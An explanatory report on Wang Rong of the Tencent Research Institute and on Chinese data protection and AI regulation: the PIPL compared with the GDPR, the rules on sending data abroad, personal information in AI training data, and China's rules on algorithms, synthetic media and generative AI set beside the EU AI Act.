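# Wang Rong of the Tencent Research Institute on Chinese data and AI regulation

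## Who Wang Rong is and where they publish

Wang Rong (王融) is a senior expert at the Tencent Research Institute, the policy research unit of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Wang writes in Chinese about data protection and AI regulation, largely on the institute's account on WeChat, Tencent's messaging and publishing app. Most of this law is recent. China's general privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), came into force in November 2021, and narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI followed within two years.

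There is little public information about Wang's career, and the name makes it harder to trace because a fifth-century court poet wrote it with the same two characters and many living people share the romanised form. Library catalogues list only one publication in this field under the name, *Deconstructing the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a Chinese-language article in the journal 大数据 ("Big Data"). The catalogues give no employer, so only the name and subject link the article to the Wang at Tencent, who probably wrote it.

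The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 27 April 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018, according to Gide's *遵守欧盟最新数据保护框架（GDPR）* (2018), a law firm's note to Chinese clients. The catalogue dates Wang's article to 1 July 2016, about nine weeks after adoption. According to the abstract, the article sets out the regulation's major changes as companies around the world were preparing to comply. The English version of the abstract describes the GDPR as already in effect, which cannot have been true that summer, so either it was mistranslated or the abstract was written later.

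Wang probably also worked earlier at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body under the industry ministry. If so, that matters because CAICT helps regulators prepare the rules that Wang now analyses from a company's side. Wang probably also wrote the 2017 book 《大数据时代：数据保护与流动规则》 ("The Age of Big Data: Rules for Data Protection and Data Flows"). Both points still need confirmation.

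### The institute and its WeChat account

The Tencent Research Institute calls itself a "public strategy research unit of Tencent" in an author's note on the bookseller Porchlight Books' page *Caict*. The same page has a note on CAICT's Internet Law Research Center, apparently a co-author, which suggests that Tencent's researchers have worked with the state's.

The institute's dean is Si Xiao, also known as Jason Si, a Tencent vice president with a doctorate in law. Si oversees the company's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology, according to CUHK's biography, *Jason 个人信息* (2026). An older conference biography from Stanford Law School, *Dean, Tencent Research Institute*, lists Si as also being Tencent's director of public policy at the time. The institute's chairman, Guo Kaitian, led its formation and has overseen Tencent's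 public policy and legal affairs since 2007, according to HKUST's *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*. The institute's leaders have therefore been responsible for both research on regulation and Tencent's position on it.

That is a reason to keep Wang's views separate from the institute's. In November 2024, for instance, the institute's website listed its article *因时制宜,面向未来* (2024), on how China handles data leaving the country. Wang works at the institute and covers this subject, but that does not establish that Wang wrote the article.

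Much of China's legal argument takes place on WeChat, where organisations and individuals run "public accounts". These work rather like newsletters, with followers receiving each article and passing it on. Law faculties use them as readily as companies do. In March 2024 a group of scholars released a complete draft of a national AI law through the account of a research institute at East China University of Political Science and Law, which the American research centre CSET (2024) then translated. The Tencent institute also uses its own account to publicise events. In November 2018 it posted *【邀请函】2018第七届北大-斯坦福互联网法律与公共政策研讨会* (Tencent Research Institute, 2018), an invitation to a conference in Shenzhen that Peking University and Stanford hosted and Tencent paid for. The programme covered both data protection and AI policy.

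Criticism of the government's drafts also appears on WeChat. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online services, data and AI, published draft measures on AI companions. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large securities firm, objected on a personal WeChat account that the draft placed very high obligations on companies, and predicted that the final version would be quite different. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding translated the post in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. Ding writes that pushing back against the government is "just part of the job" for a policy strategist at a Chinese company, and thinks foreign observers underrate this kind of criticism.

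The debate still has limits. Chinese law requires Tencent to monitor what people post on WeChat and remove what the authorities forbid. Tencent also enforces its own rules. Toh's *AI generated content regulation* describes the company banning accounts that used generative AI to produce articles in bulk. Wang therefore publishes on a platform that Wang's employer polices, partly on the state's behalf, so a politely worded objection there may understate how strongly the writer objects.

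### How a Chinese rule comes about

Laws are at the top of the system. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes them, usually after publishing drafts. The PIPL had a first draft in October 2020, a second in April 2021 and a final text that August, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the second draft. Outsiders can propose text before the first official draft appears. Zhang and Ge (2019) wrote a complete proposed statute, *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, with money from a national research fund.

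China has no single law on AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the PIPL as the statutes that regulate it instead, and notes that a 2025 amendment added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an official in the legislature's research office was still setting out views, in a journal article, on how to legislate for AI.

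Most of the detail is in lower-level departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue on their own authority. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has been the main agency issuing them for AI. It began in 2014 as a regulator of online content and belongs to both the Communist Party and the government. Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, judged it the clear leader in AI rule-making but expected its dominance to weaken as regulation moves beyond content.

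*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) gives the fullest account of how the CAC writes a rule, drawing partly on conversations with people who advised on the drafting. One of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus takes the lead. Because the agency has more expertise in content control than in machine learning or the finer points of law, the bureau consults widely, sometimes with more than a hundred experts on a single rule. Most of them comment, and a few draft passages themselves, occasionally as members of a formal drafting group. The text then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, and then to other ministries, before the CAC publishes a draft for comment from companies, scholars and the public. A revised version goes to the ministries again before the final text is published, often under several agencies' names.

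Those co-signatures can change what the rules say. The CAC alone issued the August 2021 draft of the rules on recommendation algorithms. The antitrust authority co-signed the final version, which added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition. Sheehan thinks the ban was probably added because the antitrust authority got involved.

Technical standards fill in what the rules leave vague. Committees of officials, academics and industry specialists draft them, and although many are formally voluntary, companies treat them as the working definition of compliance. Hong Yanqing, a law professor, has led the personal data protection standards project at the national information security committee and has been deputy head of the group drafting guidelines for security assessments of data exports, according to the World Economic Forum biography *Hong Yanqing*. Like rules, standards soften between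 drafts. An early version of the security standard for generative AI called for developers to keep a blacklist of data sources and never train on those sources, and ChinAI reports that later versions dropped the blacklist.

Someone in Wang's position can try to influence regulation in several ways. The most visible is the public comment period, during which drafts do change. 川島 (2025) of Kobe University, in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes how the generative AI rules turned abruptly from a heavily controlling draft in April 2023 to a July text that made more room for innovation. This shows that regulators changed their minds in three months, but not whose comments persuaded them.

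Earlier and less public ways to influence regulation may matter more. In 2019 the CAC had an industry alliance set up a technical committee, led by CAICT, to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Platform companies attended its workshops, and in January 2020 the committee asked companies to describe their deepfake software and submit recommendations. A November 2019 regulation on online audio and video already covered deepfakes in vague terms, but the CAC did not publish a fuller draft rule until January 2022, two years after the committee's request. Researchers also sit on outside bodies, such as Wang's colleague Cao Jianfeng, who belongs to an AI ethics committee and to the council of a provincial law society's communications branch, according to his World Economic Forum biography, *Jeff Jianfeng Cao*. It is hard to establish whether Wang has held such a seat or joined a drafting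 group, because the authorities do not always publish the membership.

The best-documented case of the institute's influence is a change in terminology. By early 2020 Chinese regulators had singled out deepfakes (深度伪造, literally "deep forgery") for regulation. That May the institute argued in a report that the word was unscientific as a name for all AI-generated media, and proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. It conceded that some regulation might be necessary but warned against rushing it. Sheehan found that the new term had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. In January 2022 the CAC used it in the title of a draft rule.

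Nobody outside the process knows how the term got into the rule. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or the drafters may simply have picked it up. Its adoption was only a partial win for Tencent. The institute had defined deep synthesis broadly to show off its harmless uses, and the regulators adopted that definition along with the name, so a rule that began with face-swapping videos ended up covering generated text and image enhancement too. Sheehan acknowledges that the CAC may have wanted a broad rule anyway.

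Companies also lose disputes over regulation. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an exposé of food-delivery couriers who ran red lights to meet deadlines set by the platforms' algorithms. The article went viral and angered the public. Advisers on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that it was the reason those rules protect workers scheduled by algorithms, a clause that went against the interests of two very large platforms.

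### Tencent's stake in the rules

Wang analyses rules that bind Wang's own employer. TechCentral's *China plans control of tech algorithms US can only dream of* (2021) named Tencent among the companies that the CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms would directly affect. Earlier, in November 2020, while the PIPL was still in draft, the industry ministry criticised Tencent by name over privacy. A data privacy consultant quoted in Caixin Global's *Regulator Singles Out Tencent in Diatribe on Tech Sector’s Data Privacy Failings* (2020) called the naming "quite surprising".

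AI has increased Tencent's exposure to data regulation. Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026) reports that Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who joined in December 2025, leads development of Tencent's own large language model, Hunyuan. Tencent's cloud business also sells other companies the tools to build AI agents. In Caixin's *腾讯云吴运声：企业级智能体需求翻倍增长 落地难在打通企业数据与流程* (2026), the Tencent Cloud executive Wu Yunsheng said the main difficulty was connecting agents to a client's data and processes. He gave the example of a hospital group whose assistant directs patients to the right department and flags emergencies. Such an assistant handles health data, which the PIPL classes as sensitive, so Tencent has a commercial interest in how strictly the law is read.

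None of this makes Wang's arguments wrong. Anyone can check a claim about what an article of the PIPL requires against the text. The employer matters more where readers cannot easily check, such as in an estimate of what compliance would cost a platform or in the choice of which rules to criticise. But someone inside a platform company may also know how its systems handle data in a way that few academics do. Sheehan's verdict on the deep synthesis report seems a fair model. The report's conclusions were convenient for Tencent, but it was well researched and had a point, since "deepfake" was a poor name for everything the regulators were lumping together.

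What large Chinese companies publish also does not necessarily reflect the government's views. Tencent and Alibaba refused to give customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme, according to press reports that Ding cites. A Tencent researcher who recommends lighter rules is probably representing interests that differ from the regulator's.

### The rules in date order

The Chinese entries on algorithms and AI follow *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun. The other entries cover the data rules and the two EU laws used for comparison.

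- 25 May 2018: the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, begins to apply.
- 1 November 2021: the PIPL, China's counterpart, comes into force.
- 1 March 2022: the Algorithm Provisions, on recommendation algorithms, come into force.
- 10 January 2023: the Deep Synthesis Provisions, on media that algorithms generate or alter, come into force.
- 15 August 2023: the Interim Measures, on generative AI services for the public, come into force.
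- 22 March 2024: China relaxes its controls on sending data abroad, a change that 段, 胡 and colleagues (2024), in *春和景明，波澜不惊*, expect to cut many companies' compliance work sharply.
- 2024: the EU adopts its AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk.
- 10 April 2026: the CAC and four other agencies issue the final measures on AI companions, which the University of Cologne's law blog calls the first national rules of their kind.

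## Personal data, transfers abroad and AI training data

Wang's fullest confirmed statement of views on data law is a short speech comparing the PIPL with the GDPR. Wang gave it on 12 October 2023 in Kyoto, at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. The CAC, which enforces the PIPL, hosted the session, and Digital Watch's *Rule of Law for Data Governance* (2023) lists a deputy head of the CAC's legal bureau among the speakers. Wang probably also wrote a 2015 article on who owns data and a 2018 article comparing American and European transfer policy, but neither attribution has been confirmed.

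### The PIPL beside the GDPR

The PIPL requires a legal ground for every use of information about an identifiable person. Consent is the first ground in Article 13. An organisation can use the information without consent where it needs to do so to carry out a contract with the person, manage staff under lawful workplace rules, meet a legal duty or deal with an emergency. Two others cover journalism in the public interest and the reasonable use of information that is already public. Article 13 also allows other laws to add grounds.

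Most of the GDPR's six grounds have a counterpart in that list. The main exception is "legitimate interests", which lets an organisation use personal data without consent if it has a genuine reason, needs the data for it, and the person's own interests do not outweigh that reason. A shop that screens orders for fraud can usually rely on this ground in Europe, but in China it has to show that the contract or a legal duty makes the check necessary, or get the customer's consent. When the PIPL took effect, Fortune (2021) identified the lack of this ground as the critical difference for foreign companies. Under the PIPL, a company that relies on consent must also get "separate consent", meaning agreement to one specific thing outside the general terms of service, before it handles sensitive data or sends data abroad.

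In Kyoto, Wang presented the Tencent institute's comparison of the PIPL and the GDPR, which was made to help companies comply. According to the transcript published by Digital Watch, Wang argued that the PIPL follows the general principles that the GDPR represents. The PIPL is a single law for all sectors, public and private, and it has the same basic parts as the GDPR: grounds for processing, individual rights, and duties for data handlers. Wang said that the PIPL broadly matches the GDPR in strictness and is "even more stringent" in some respects. The forum's own captions, in IGF's *Open Forum #50 Rule of Law for Data Governance* (2023), have the same wording.

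Wang did not say which respects, but there are several possibilities in the legal texts besides the missing ground. The PIPL's highest fine is 5% of the previous year's turnover, compared with 4% under the GDPR. PwC notes that the PIPL also lets close relatives see, correct and delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate purposes, whereas the GDPR does not cover dead people's data.

Wang's point about the public sector is weaker. The PIPL binds state bodies, but Article 35 excuses them from telling people about the use of their data when that would interfere with their duties. European police forces also work under separate rules, so China differs in its supervision, not in having exemptions alone. The GDPR requires an independent authority in every member state, and the CAC is not independent.

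The legal scholar Charles Chao Wang (2025), in *Law and Practice of Personal Data Protection in the Digital World*, makes the most serious case against treating the Chinese and European systems as equivalent. In Chinese data law, the "public interest" includes having companies screen users' information for censorship and national security. Charles Chao Wang worries that the government could use this to tighten its control over what people can share, and attributes the differences from Europe partly to a national strategy of building globally competitive platforms. His argument is compatible with Wang Rong's comparison, which was about what companies have to do. A company can face nearly the same duties in both places while its users have much less protection from the state in China.

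Wang also argued that a strict law is good for platforms, including Tencent. One reason was consumer trust, which Wang called a core issue in the digital society. The other was that data now passes through many organisations, so a law that defines each one's responsibilities makes it easier for them to work together.

Angela Huyue Zhang (2021), a law professor who was not responding to Wang, agrees that the PIPL could help the largest companies, but on the grounds that strict privacy rules may put smaller firms and newcomers at a disadvantage. Zhang's example is ByteDance, which grew by using algorithms to learn what people liked and recommend content and advertisements. Zhang argues that under stricter rules ByteDance could never have gathered enough data to challenge the established firms. In the speech, Wang unintentionally gave this argument some support by describing Tencent's in-house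 privacy platform, its research on privacy technology and its system for answering users' requests, all of which a start-up would struggle to afford.

### Three routes for sending data abroad

A company that sends personal information out of China, or lets someone abroad read it, may need to use one of three routes:

- Security assessment: the company tells the CAC what it wants to send, to whom and with what risks, and the CAC decides whether to allow it.
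- Standard contract: the company and the foreign recipient sign the CAC's template, and the company files it with the provincial regulator.
- Certification: a professional body that the regulators have approved examines how the company protects the data. This suits corporate groups that regularly move data between their own offices.

Before March 2024, almost any export of personal information, however small, required a security assessment, a standard contract or certification. A company needed the assessment if it held data on more than a million people, or if it had exported data on 100,000 people since the start of the previous year. Ye Chuanxing and Yan Wenguang, in *论中国数据跨境制度的现状、问题与纾困路径*, complained that the rules overlapped awkwardly and fitted poorly with international ones, leaving companies with high costs and disappointing results.

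The CAC's provisions of 22 March 2024 raised the thresholds and exempted small transfers. The table applies to companies that do not run critical infrastructure such as power grids. The count restarts every 1 January.

| What the company sends abroad in the year | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three routes |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to just under 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
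| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary information on 1 million people or more, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
| Any "important data", a category that covers risks to national security or the economy | Security assessment |

Some transfers are exempt whatever their size, including those needed to book a customer's foreign hotel, deliver an overseas purchase or manage a company's own staff. Free-trade zones can also publish lists of restricted data, and companies there may export anything not on their zone's list without using any of the three routes.

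Suppose the Chinese branch of a French cosmetics chain sends its head office the names, phone numbers and purchases of 600,000 loyalty-card holders, along with the personnel files of 300 employees. The personnel files are exempt only if head office needs them to manage the staff. The 600,000 customers fall in the middle band, so the branch can choose between the standard contract and certification. With a single recipient, the contract is probably simpler. The branch assesses the privacy risks, signs the contract, and files the assessment and the contract within ten working days of the contract taking effect. If it relies on its customers' consent, it needs their separate consent to the transfer.

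If the chain's app also recorded the skin conditions of 12,000 customers, sending those records to Paris would trigger a security assessment, because health data is sensitive. The branch could avoid the assessment by keeping the skin records in China. Under the old rules, it would have needed one for the loyalty card data alone.

No confirmed text gives Wang's opinion of these rules. Other speakers at the Kyoto session discussed the draft relaxation, which the CAC had published two weeks earlier, but Wang spoke only about data moving between institutions. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, defended the Chinese system there, arguing that no country allows data to leave unconditionally and that China gives equal weight to security and use.

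Another speaker, Hosuk Lee-Makiyama of the European Centre for International Political Economy, said that "trust" in data transfers is really a question of whether two countries' laws are equivalent. If so, Wang's comparison matters more, because a PIPL that matches the GDPR ought to make it easier to send European data to China. But in May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that European users' data was as well protected when staff in China accessed it. The problem was China's security and intelligence laws, which a comparison of the PIPL with the GDPR does not cover.

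The relaxation has also delivered less than some companies hoped. A year later, Trivium China's *CAC promises more experimentation on cross-border data flow mechanisms* (2025) called progress "very slow", though the central bank and the industry ministry were preparing guidelines for particular sectors. Detailed rules for the certification route took effect only in January 2026.

Employees can also send personal data abroad without realising it, for example by pasting a customer's complaint into a generative AI chatbot hosted overseas. In *生成式人工智能数据跨境流动的法律风险与规制路径*, Song Yanmin (2026) considers the law on such flows incomplete and recommends that countries recognise each other's security standards.

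### Training a model on personal information

Article 7 of the Interim Measures extends the consent rule to generative AI. Companies that offer these services to the public must use data and underlying models from lawful sources and must not infringe intellectual property. Where the training data includes personal information, they need consent or another legal basis. They must also take effective steps to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The April 2023 draft would have required them to guarantee those qualities, which no company could do for text copied from the open web.

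Asking for consent is practical when the developer knows whose data it wants. Diao (2025), in *Analysis of Legal Issues Related to Personalized Synthetic Content*, a presentation by a Tencent legal executive, cites the consent requirement in connection with AI covers of songs, where the developer can identify the singer and ask. A language model, however, is trained on an enormous number of web pages, and its developer has no practical way to contact everyone they mention. The developer also cannot tell those people precisely what it will do with their information, since the finished model may answer questions on almost anything.

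Shi Min and Yang Haijun, officials at Shanghai's internet regulator, wrote in *大语言模型数据隐私保护的难点与探索* (2024) that large language models make it harder to obtain informed consent and to follow the rule that companies collect only the data they need.

In Europe a developer can argue that training is a legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this argument could succeed under certain conditions. It issued guidelines on web scraping for generative AI in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Chinese developers cannot rely on legitimate interest, so the greater strictness that Wang described is an obstacle for them. Their best alternative is Article 27 of the PIPL, which allows the use of information already public "within a reasonable scope" unless the person objects, and requires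 consent if the use would significantly affect them.

The main dispute is whether training falls within a reasonable scope. A doctor who puts a phone number on a clinic's website wants patients to call, and probably does not expect the number to be used to train a chatbot. *生成式AI对个人信息保护的挑战与风险规制* argues that training has trouble passing the test on either the purpose or the context of the original disclosure, and recommends changing the rules to accommodate training.

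Zhang Xinbao (2024), in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*, proposes that courts and regulators solve the problem by interpreting the purpose of publication broadly enough to include training. Private information would still need consent, but with more flexible rules on purpose and notice. Zhang would also let a company sued for harm cite its compliance with the regulator's requirements to show that it was not at fault.

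That is generous to developers, especially since the people affected may never learn that a model used their data. Wang Wanqing (2026), in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, also favours open use of public data but would require more of developers. They would assess the effects of scraping before they began, and would seek access through a site's official data interface where scraping might harm the site's competitive interests. Once the product was on the market, they would disclose information about the training data so that people could intervene. This approach seems better, because the right to object in Article 27 is of little use to people who don't know their data was used.

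Deleting personal data from a trained model is harder still. The PIPL lets people demand deletion when, for example, they withdraw consent or the company no longer needs the data. A company can find and erase a person's address in a customer database, but training adjusts billions of numerical settings in a model, and no single setting holds the address. Even if the developer deletes the source page from its archive, the existing model may still reproduce what it learned. Retraining without the page is the surest remedy, but it is very expensive. Filtering the model's answers is cheap but leaves the information in the model. *The Right to Erasure of Personal Information in Large Language Models* (Mo, 2025) identifies the models' opacity and the need for retraining as the central obstacles.

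Under Article 47 of the PIPL, when deleting personal data is technically difficult, the company must stop doing anything with the data except storing and securing it. That works for an old backup tape, but how the rule applies to an AI model depends largely on whether the model's parameters count as personal information. If they do, a literal reading might require the company to stop running the model. Otherwise, the company only has to delete the data from its archive. The EDPB has said that European regulators should decide this question model by model.

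No confirmed text records what Wang would do about training data. Wang did not mention generative AI in the Kyoto speech, although the Interim Measures had taken effect two months earlier, but listed privacy technologies that Tencent was developing, two of which are relevant to training data. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the resulting adjustments. Hospitals could use it to build a diagnostic model together without pooling patient records. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs. Three firms could find their average salary if each split its figure into three random parts, kept one, gave one to each of the others, and published only the total of the parts it then held.

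Both techniques reduce the number of people who see the raw data, which helps prevent leaks and perhaps helps with transfers abroad. Neither provides a legal basis for using the data. A model trained by federated learning has still learned from the patients' records, and a patient who wants to be forgotten faces the same difficulty as before.

### Who owns the data

A developer may also need permission from the company that holds the data, depending on whether Chinese law gives that company property rights in it. Wang Liming (2023), in *数据何以确权*, argues that the law should grant such rights. Under this two-layer proposal, the people and organisations that data comes from would keep their existing rights, and the company that processes it would gain rights to hold, use, profit from and dispose of it. Wang Liming thinks competition law, intellectual property and the PIPL leave gaps, and that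 the new rights would reward the work of producing data and encourage trade in it.

Zhou Hanhua (2023), in *数据确权的误区*, thinks it is a mistake to establish rights in data. Zhou argues that data needs only a "liability rule", under which someone who causes harm pays compensation, and that Chinese law already protects data more strongly than that. Splitting each dataset into a bundle of rights would let too many people veto its use and leave the data underused. This objection is especially strong for AI training, since a developer might have to negotiate with thousands of websites as well as the people mentioned on them. Wang's 2015 article, if confirmed, would show Wang's position on this question before generative AI made it more important.

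### The rules of 2025 and 2026

China's newer rules have added duties without settling these arguments. The Regulations on Network Data Security Management took effect in January 2025. Article 19 makes providers of generative AI responsible for the security of their training data, as Chen (2025) explains in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. Article 24 covers automated collection, which would include scraping. A company that cannot avoid collecting personal information without proper consent must delete or anonymise it. Where that is technically difficult, the same fallback applies as under the PIPL.

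Regulators have since drafted rules for the largest holders of data. Caixin Global's *China's AI Boom Raises the Stakes for Personal Data Protection* (2026) discusses draft rules that would require them to use encryption, access controls and anonymisation. Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data* describes a draft requirement to keep personal data in data centres that meet state conditions. Geopolitechs thinks this would clearly benefit companies that already run their own cloud infrastructure, including Tencent. No comment by Wang on either proposal has been confirmed.

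## China's rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, compared with the EU and US

No confirmed text by Wang assesses China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, or compares China's approach with European or American AI policy. The closest is Wang's argument in Kyoto that a strict privacy law helps platforms, because consumers trust them more and each organisation knows its responsibilities. Wang did not apply that argument to AI, but it is worth testing against these rules, which give companies like Tencent many new responsibilities.

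### Recommendation algorithms

The Algorithm Provisions cover online services in mainland China that use algorithms to decide what to show people or how to treat them. Under Article 2, these include algorithms that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or make scheduling decisions, such as which courier gets an order.

Companies whose services could sway public opinion or help people organise, such as short-video apps, must file their algorithms with the CAC. They have ten working days from launch to submit each algorithm's type and purpose, an assessment of their own risks and a summary for the public. If the paperwork is complete, the CAC issues a filing number within 30 working days, and the company displays it on its website or app.

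Lawyers disagree about whether this filing is only a record, which would let a company launch first and report afterwards, or something closer to a licence, which the CAC could refuse on the merits. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues for treating it as a purely factual step that does not itself grant or remove rights. Liu also finds that the rules are unclear about what companies have to file and lack a proper mechanism for publishing the information.

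Article 8 also effectively requires companies to audit themselves. They must regularly review, assess and verify their algorithms, including the models, data and results. Officials can inspect a company and demand data and technical help.

Article 17 gives users more direct control. A company must offer either a version of the service that ignores their personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendations off. It must also let them choose or delete the tags it uses to profile them. A shopper tagged as a new parent could delete that tag and keep the other recommendations.

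Xiong Jie welcomed the option to turn off algorithmic recommendations when the rules took effect in March 2022, in an article that the American think tank CSIS translated as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. Xiong thought the option met users' real needs and set a global precedent, but apparently doubted that anyone could verify the audits, and asked whether companies should have to get users to opt in.

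The doubt about audits seems right. A recommendation model keeps learning from what people click, so the version a company reviewed in March could behave differently by May. An inspector who wants to check the review needs the same data and a good deal of engineering skill, and the company has more of both. The EU deals with this partly through its 2022 Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms pay for an independent audit every year. Those auditors still depend on the platform for access, but they aren't its employees.

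Whether to require users to opt in to personalisation is a harder question. Most people never change their settings, so a right to switch personalisation off leaves it on for nearly everyone. An opt-in rule would reverse that, but it would be very costly for companies that sell advertising around personalised feeds. It might not protect users much either, if they agreed to the prompt as automatically as they accept cookies. The EU also chose not to require an opt-in, but the largest platforms must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling.

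Three years later, the CAC ran a campaign against "information bubbles", feeds that narrow the range of what people see, which suggests that the off switch and the internal audits had not solved the problem. Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*, reports that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and other platforms began overhauling their algorithms after the campaign. Douyin added a tool for users to evaluate their content preferences.

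That also weakens the case for applying Wang's trust argument to algorithms. A strict rule gives people reason to trust a platform only if they believe someone checks whether the platform obeys it.

### Synthetic media

The Deep Synthesis Provisions took their name from the Tencent institute's 2020 report, but no source credits Wang with coining the term or helping to promote it.

These rules divide responsibility among the company that offers the service, the company that supplies the technology and the user. When someone makes a video with a face-swapping app that runs on another company's model, the app's operator must first verify the user's identity through a mobile number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service, and must not let unverified users publish. The operator must also prompt the user to tell the person whose face appears in the video and get that person's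 separate consent.

The app then embeds a technical mark in the video that does not interfere with viewing, and adds a visible notice if the result could mislead the public. Nobody may remove or hide the mark or the notice. The company that supplied the model has duties over training data and technical security.

This fits Wang's point about responsibilities well, since each party can tell roughly what it has to do. The main gap was the role of the platform where the video ends up, and further labelling measures filled it in September 2025. A platform such as WeChat now has to check a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, for the hidden mark. If the platform finds the mark, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the uploader declares that AI made the video, it tells viewers that the video may be AI-generated. If it only detects signs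 of AI, it labels the video as suspected AI-generated content.

The labelling system works best on people who have no reason to evade it. A screen recording of a video lacks the original's metadata, the visible label is easy to crop out, and someone who runs an open model on a home computer may never add either. The measures also let users ask for a version without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a record for at least six months.

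Identity checks make up for some of this, because the police can trace a fraudulent video to an account and the account to a person. They can trace a satirical video about an official the same way. The checks may make consumers trust the app more but also make them more cautious about what they create with it.

The EU AI Act requires labelling but not identity checks. Under Article 50, companies that build generative AI systems must mark the output so that software can detect it, and those who publish a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter disclosure for plainly artistic or satirical work. The first draft of the EU's code of practice on labelling came out in December 2025, according to Merits & Tree, three months after China's detailed labelling measures took effect.

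### Generative AI

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, China already had rules that covered much of what it did. The Algorithm Provisions apply to algorithms that generate content, and Han Kun advised clients on these rules in February 2023 in *探析生成式 AI 系列（一）* (2023). The CAC nevertheless published separate draft rules on 11 April 2023.

The draft alarmed companies. According to a commentary in China Daily (2023), the duties it proposed would bring "heavy transaction and social costs". Sun and Zeng note in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that companies and legal experts had made many of their views public by the time the comment period closed on 10 May. The final text followed on 13 July. The turn towards innovation that 川島 describes is easiest to see by comparing the two versions clause by clause.

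| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Anyone who develops or uses generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Services offered to the public there; research and internal use are exempt |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every provider, before launch | Services that could sway public opinion or help people organise |
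| Identity checks | Every user | No separate requirement |
| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Act promptly, for example by retraining, and report to the regulator |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), suspension or termination | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension |

The exemption for research and internal use probably mattered most. According to Han Kun's *平衡与发展* (2023), it greatly lightened the burden on companies developing models and reassured those that wanted to use generative AI in their own work. A bank can give its staff a chatbot that summarises contracts without following the Interim Measures, but it has to follow them if it puts the same chatbot in its customer app. The PIPL still applies if the contracts contain personal information, because the exemption is only from the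 Interim Measures.

The change on accuracy also mattered, because language models produce likely text and sometimes get facts wrong. Under the draft, every invented court case or wrong date would have broken the rule. Dropping the identity check made less difference, since the Deep Synthesis Provisions already require one.

PwC sees the removal of the fines and of the power to terminate a service as part of a gentler approach that emphasizes correction over punishment. The fines would have been trivial for a large company, and under the final text penalties in other laws still apply, including the PIPL's much larger ones. Criminal law also applies. According to Merits & Tree, an appeal court in January 2026 heard China's first case in which an AI service provider had received a criminal sentence over pornographic content.

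The final text also kept the rule that a provider is legally responsible, as the producer, for generated content. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* concluded that the main purpose was still control.

In practice a public chatbot needs the CAC's approval, even though the measures call the process an assessment and a filing. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services. A 2024 technical standard describes how companies should test a model before they apply. They prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it has to refuse at least 95% of them. They also prepare at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second test stops a company from passing the first with a model that avoids politics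 altogether.

The CAC has enforced its AI rules on a large scale. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree.

### Europe's single law and America's many

The EU instead wrote one law for AI in general. *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控* (East China University of Political Science and Law, 2026), a compliance guide for Chinese companies, explains that the AI Act sorts systems by risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, need risk management, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine, and spam filters face almost no requirements. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models,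 the kind that power chatbots.

A single law gives companies one place to look, but it is slow to write and hard to keep current. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the EU had to add most of the rules on general-purpose models during negotiations. The CAC issued a final rule less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. In June 2026, the EU also had to amend its law to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which the Commission had proposed delaying to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

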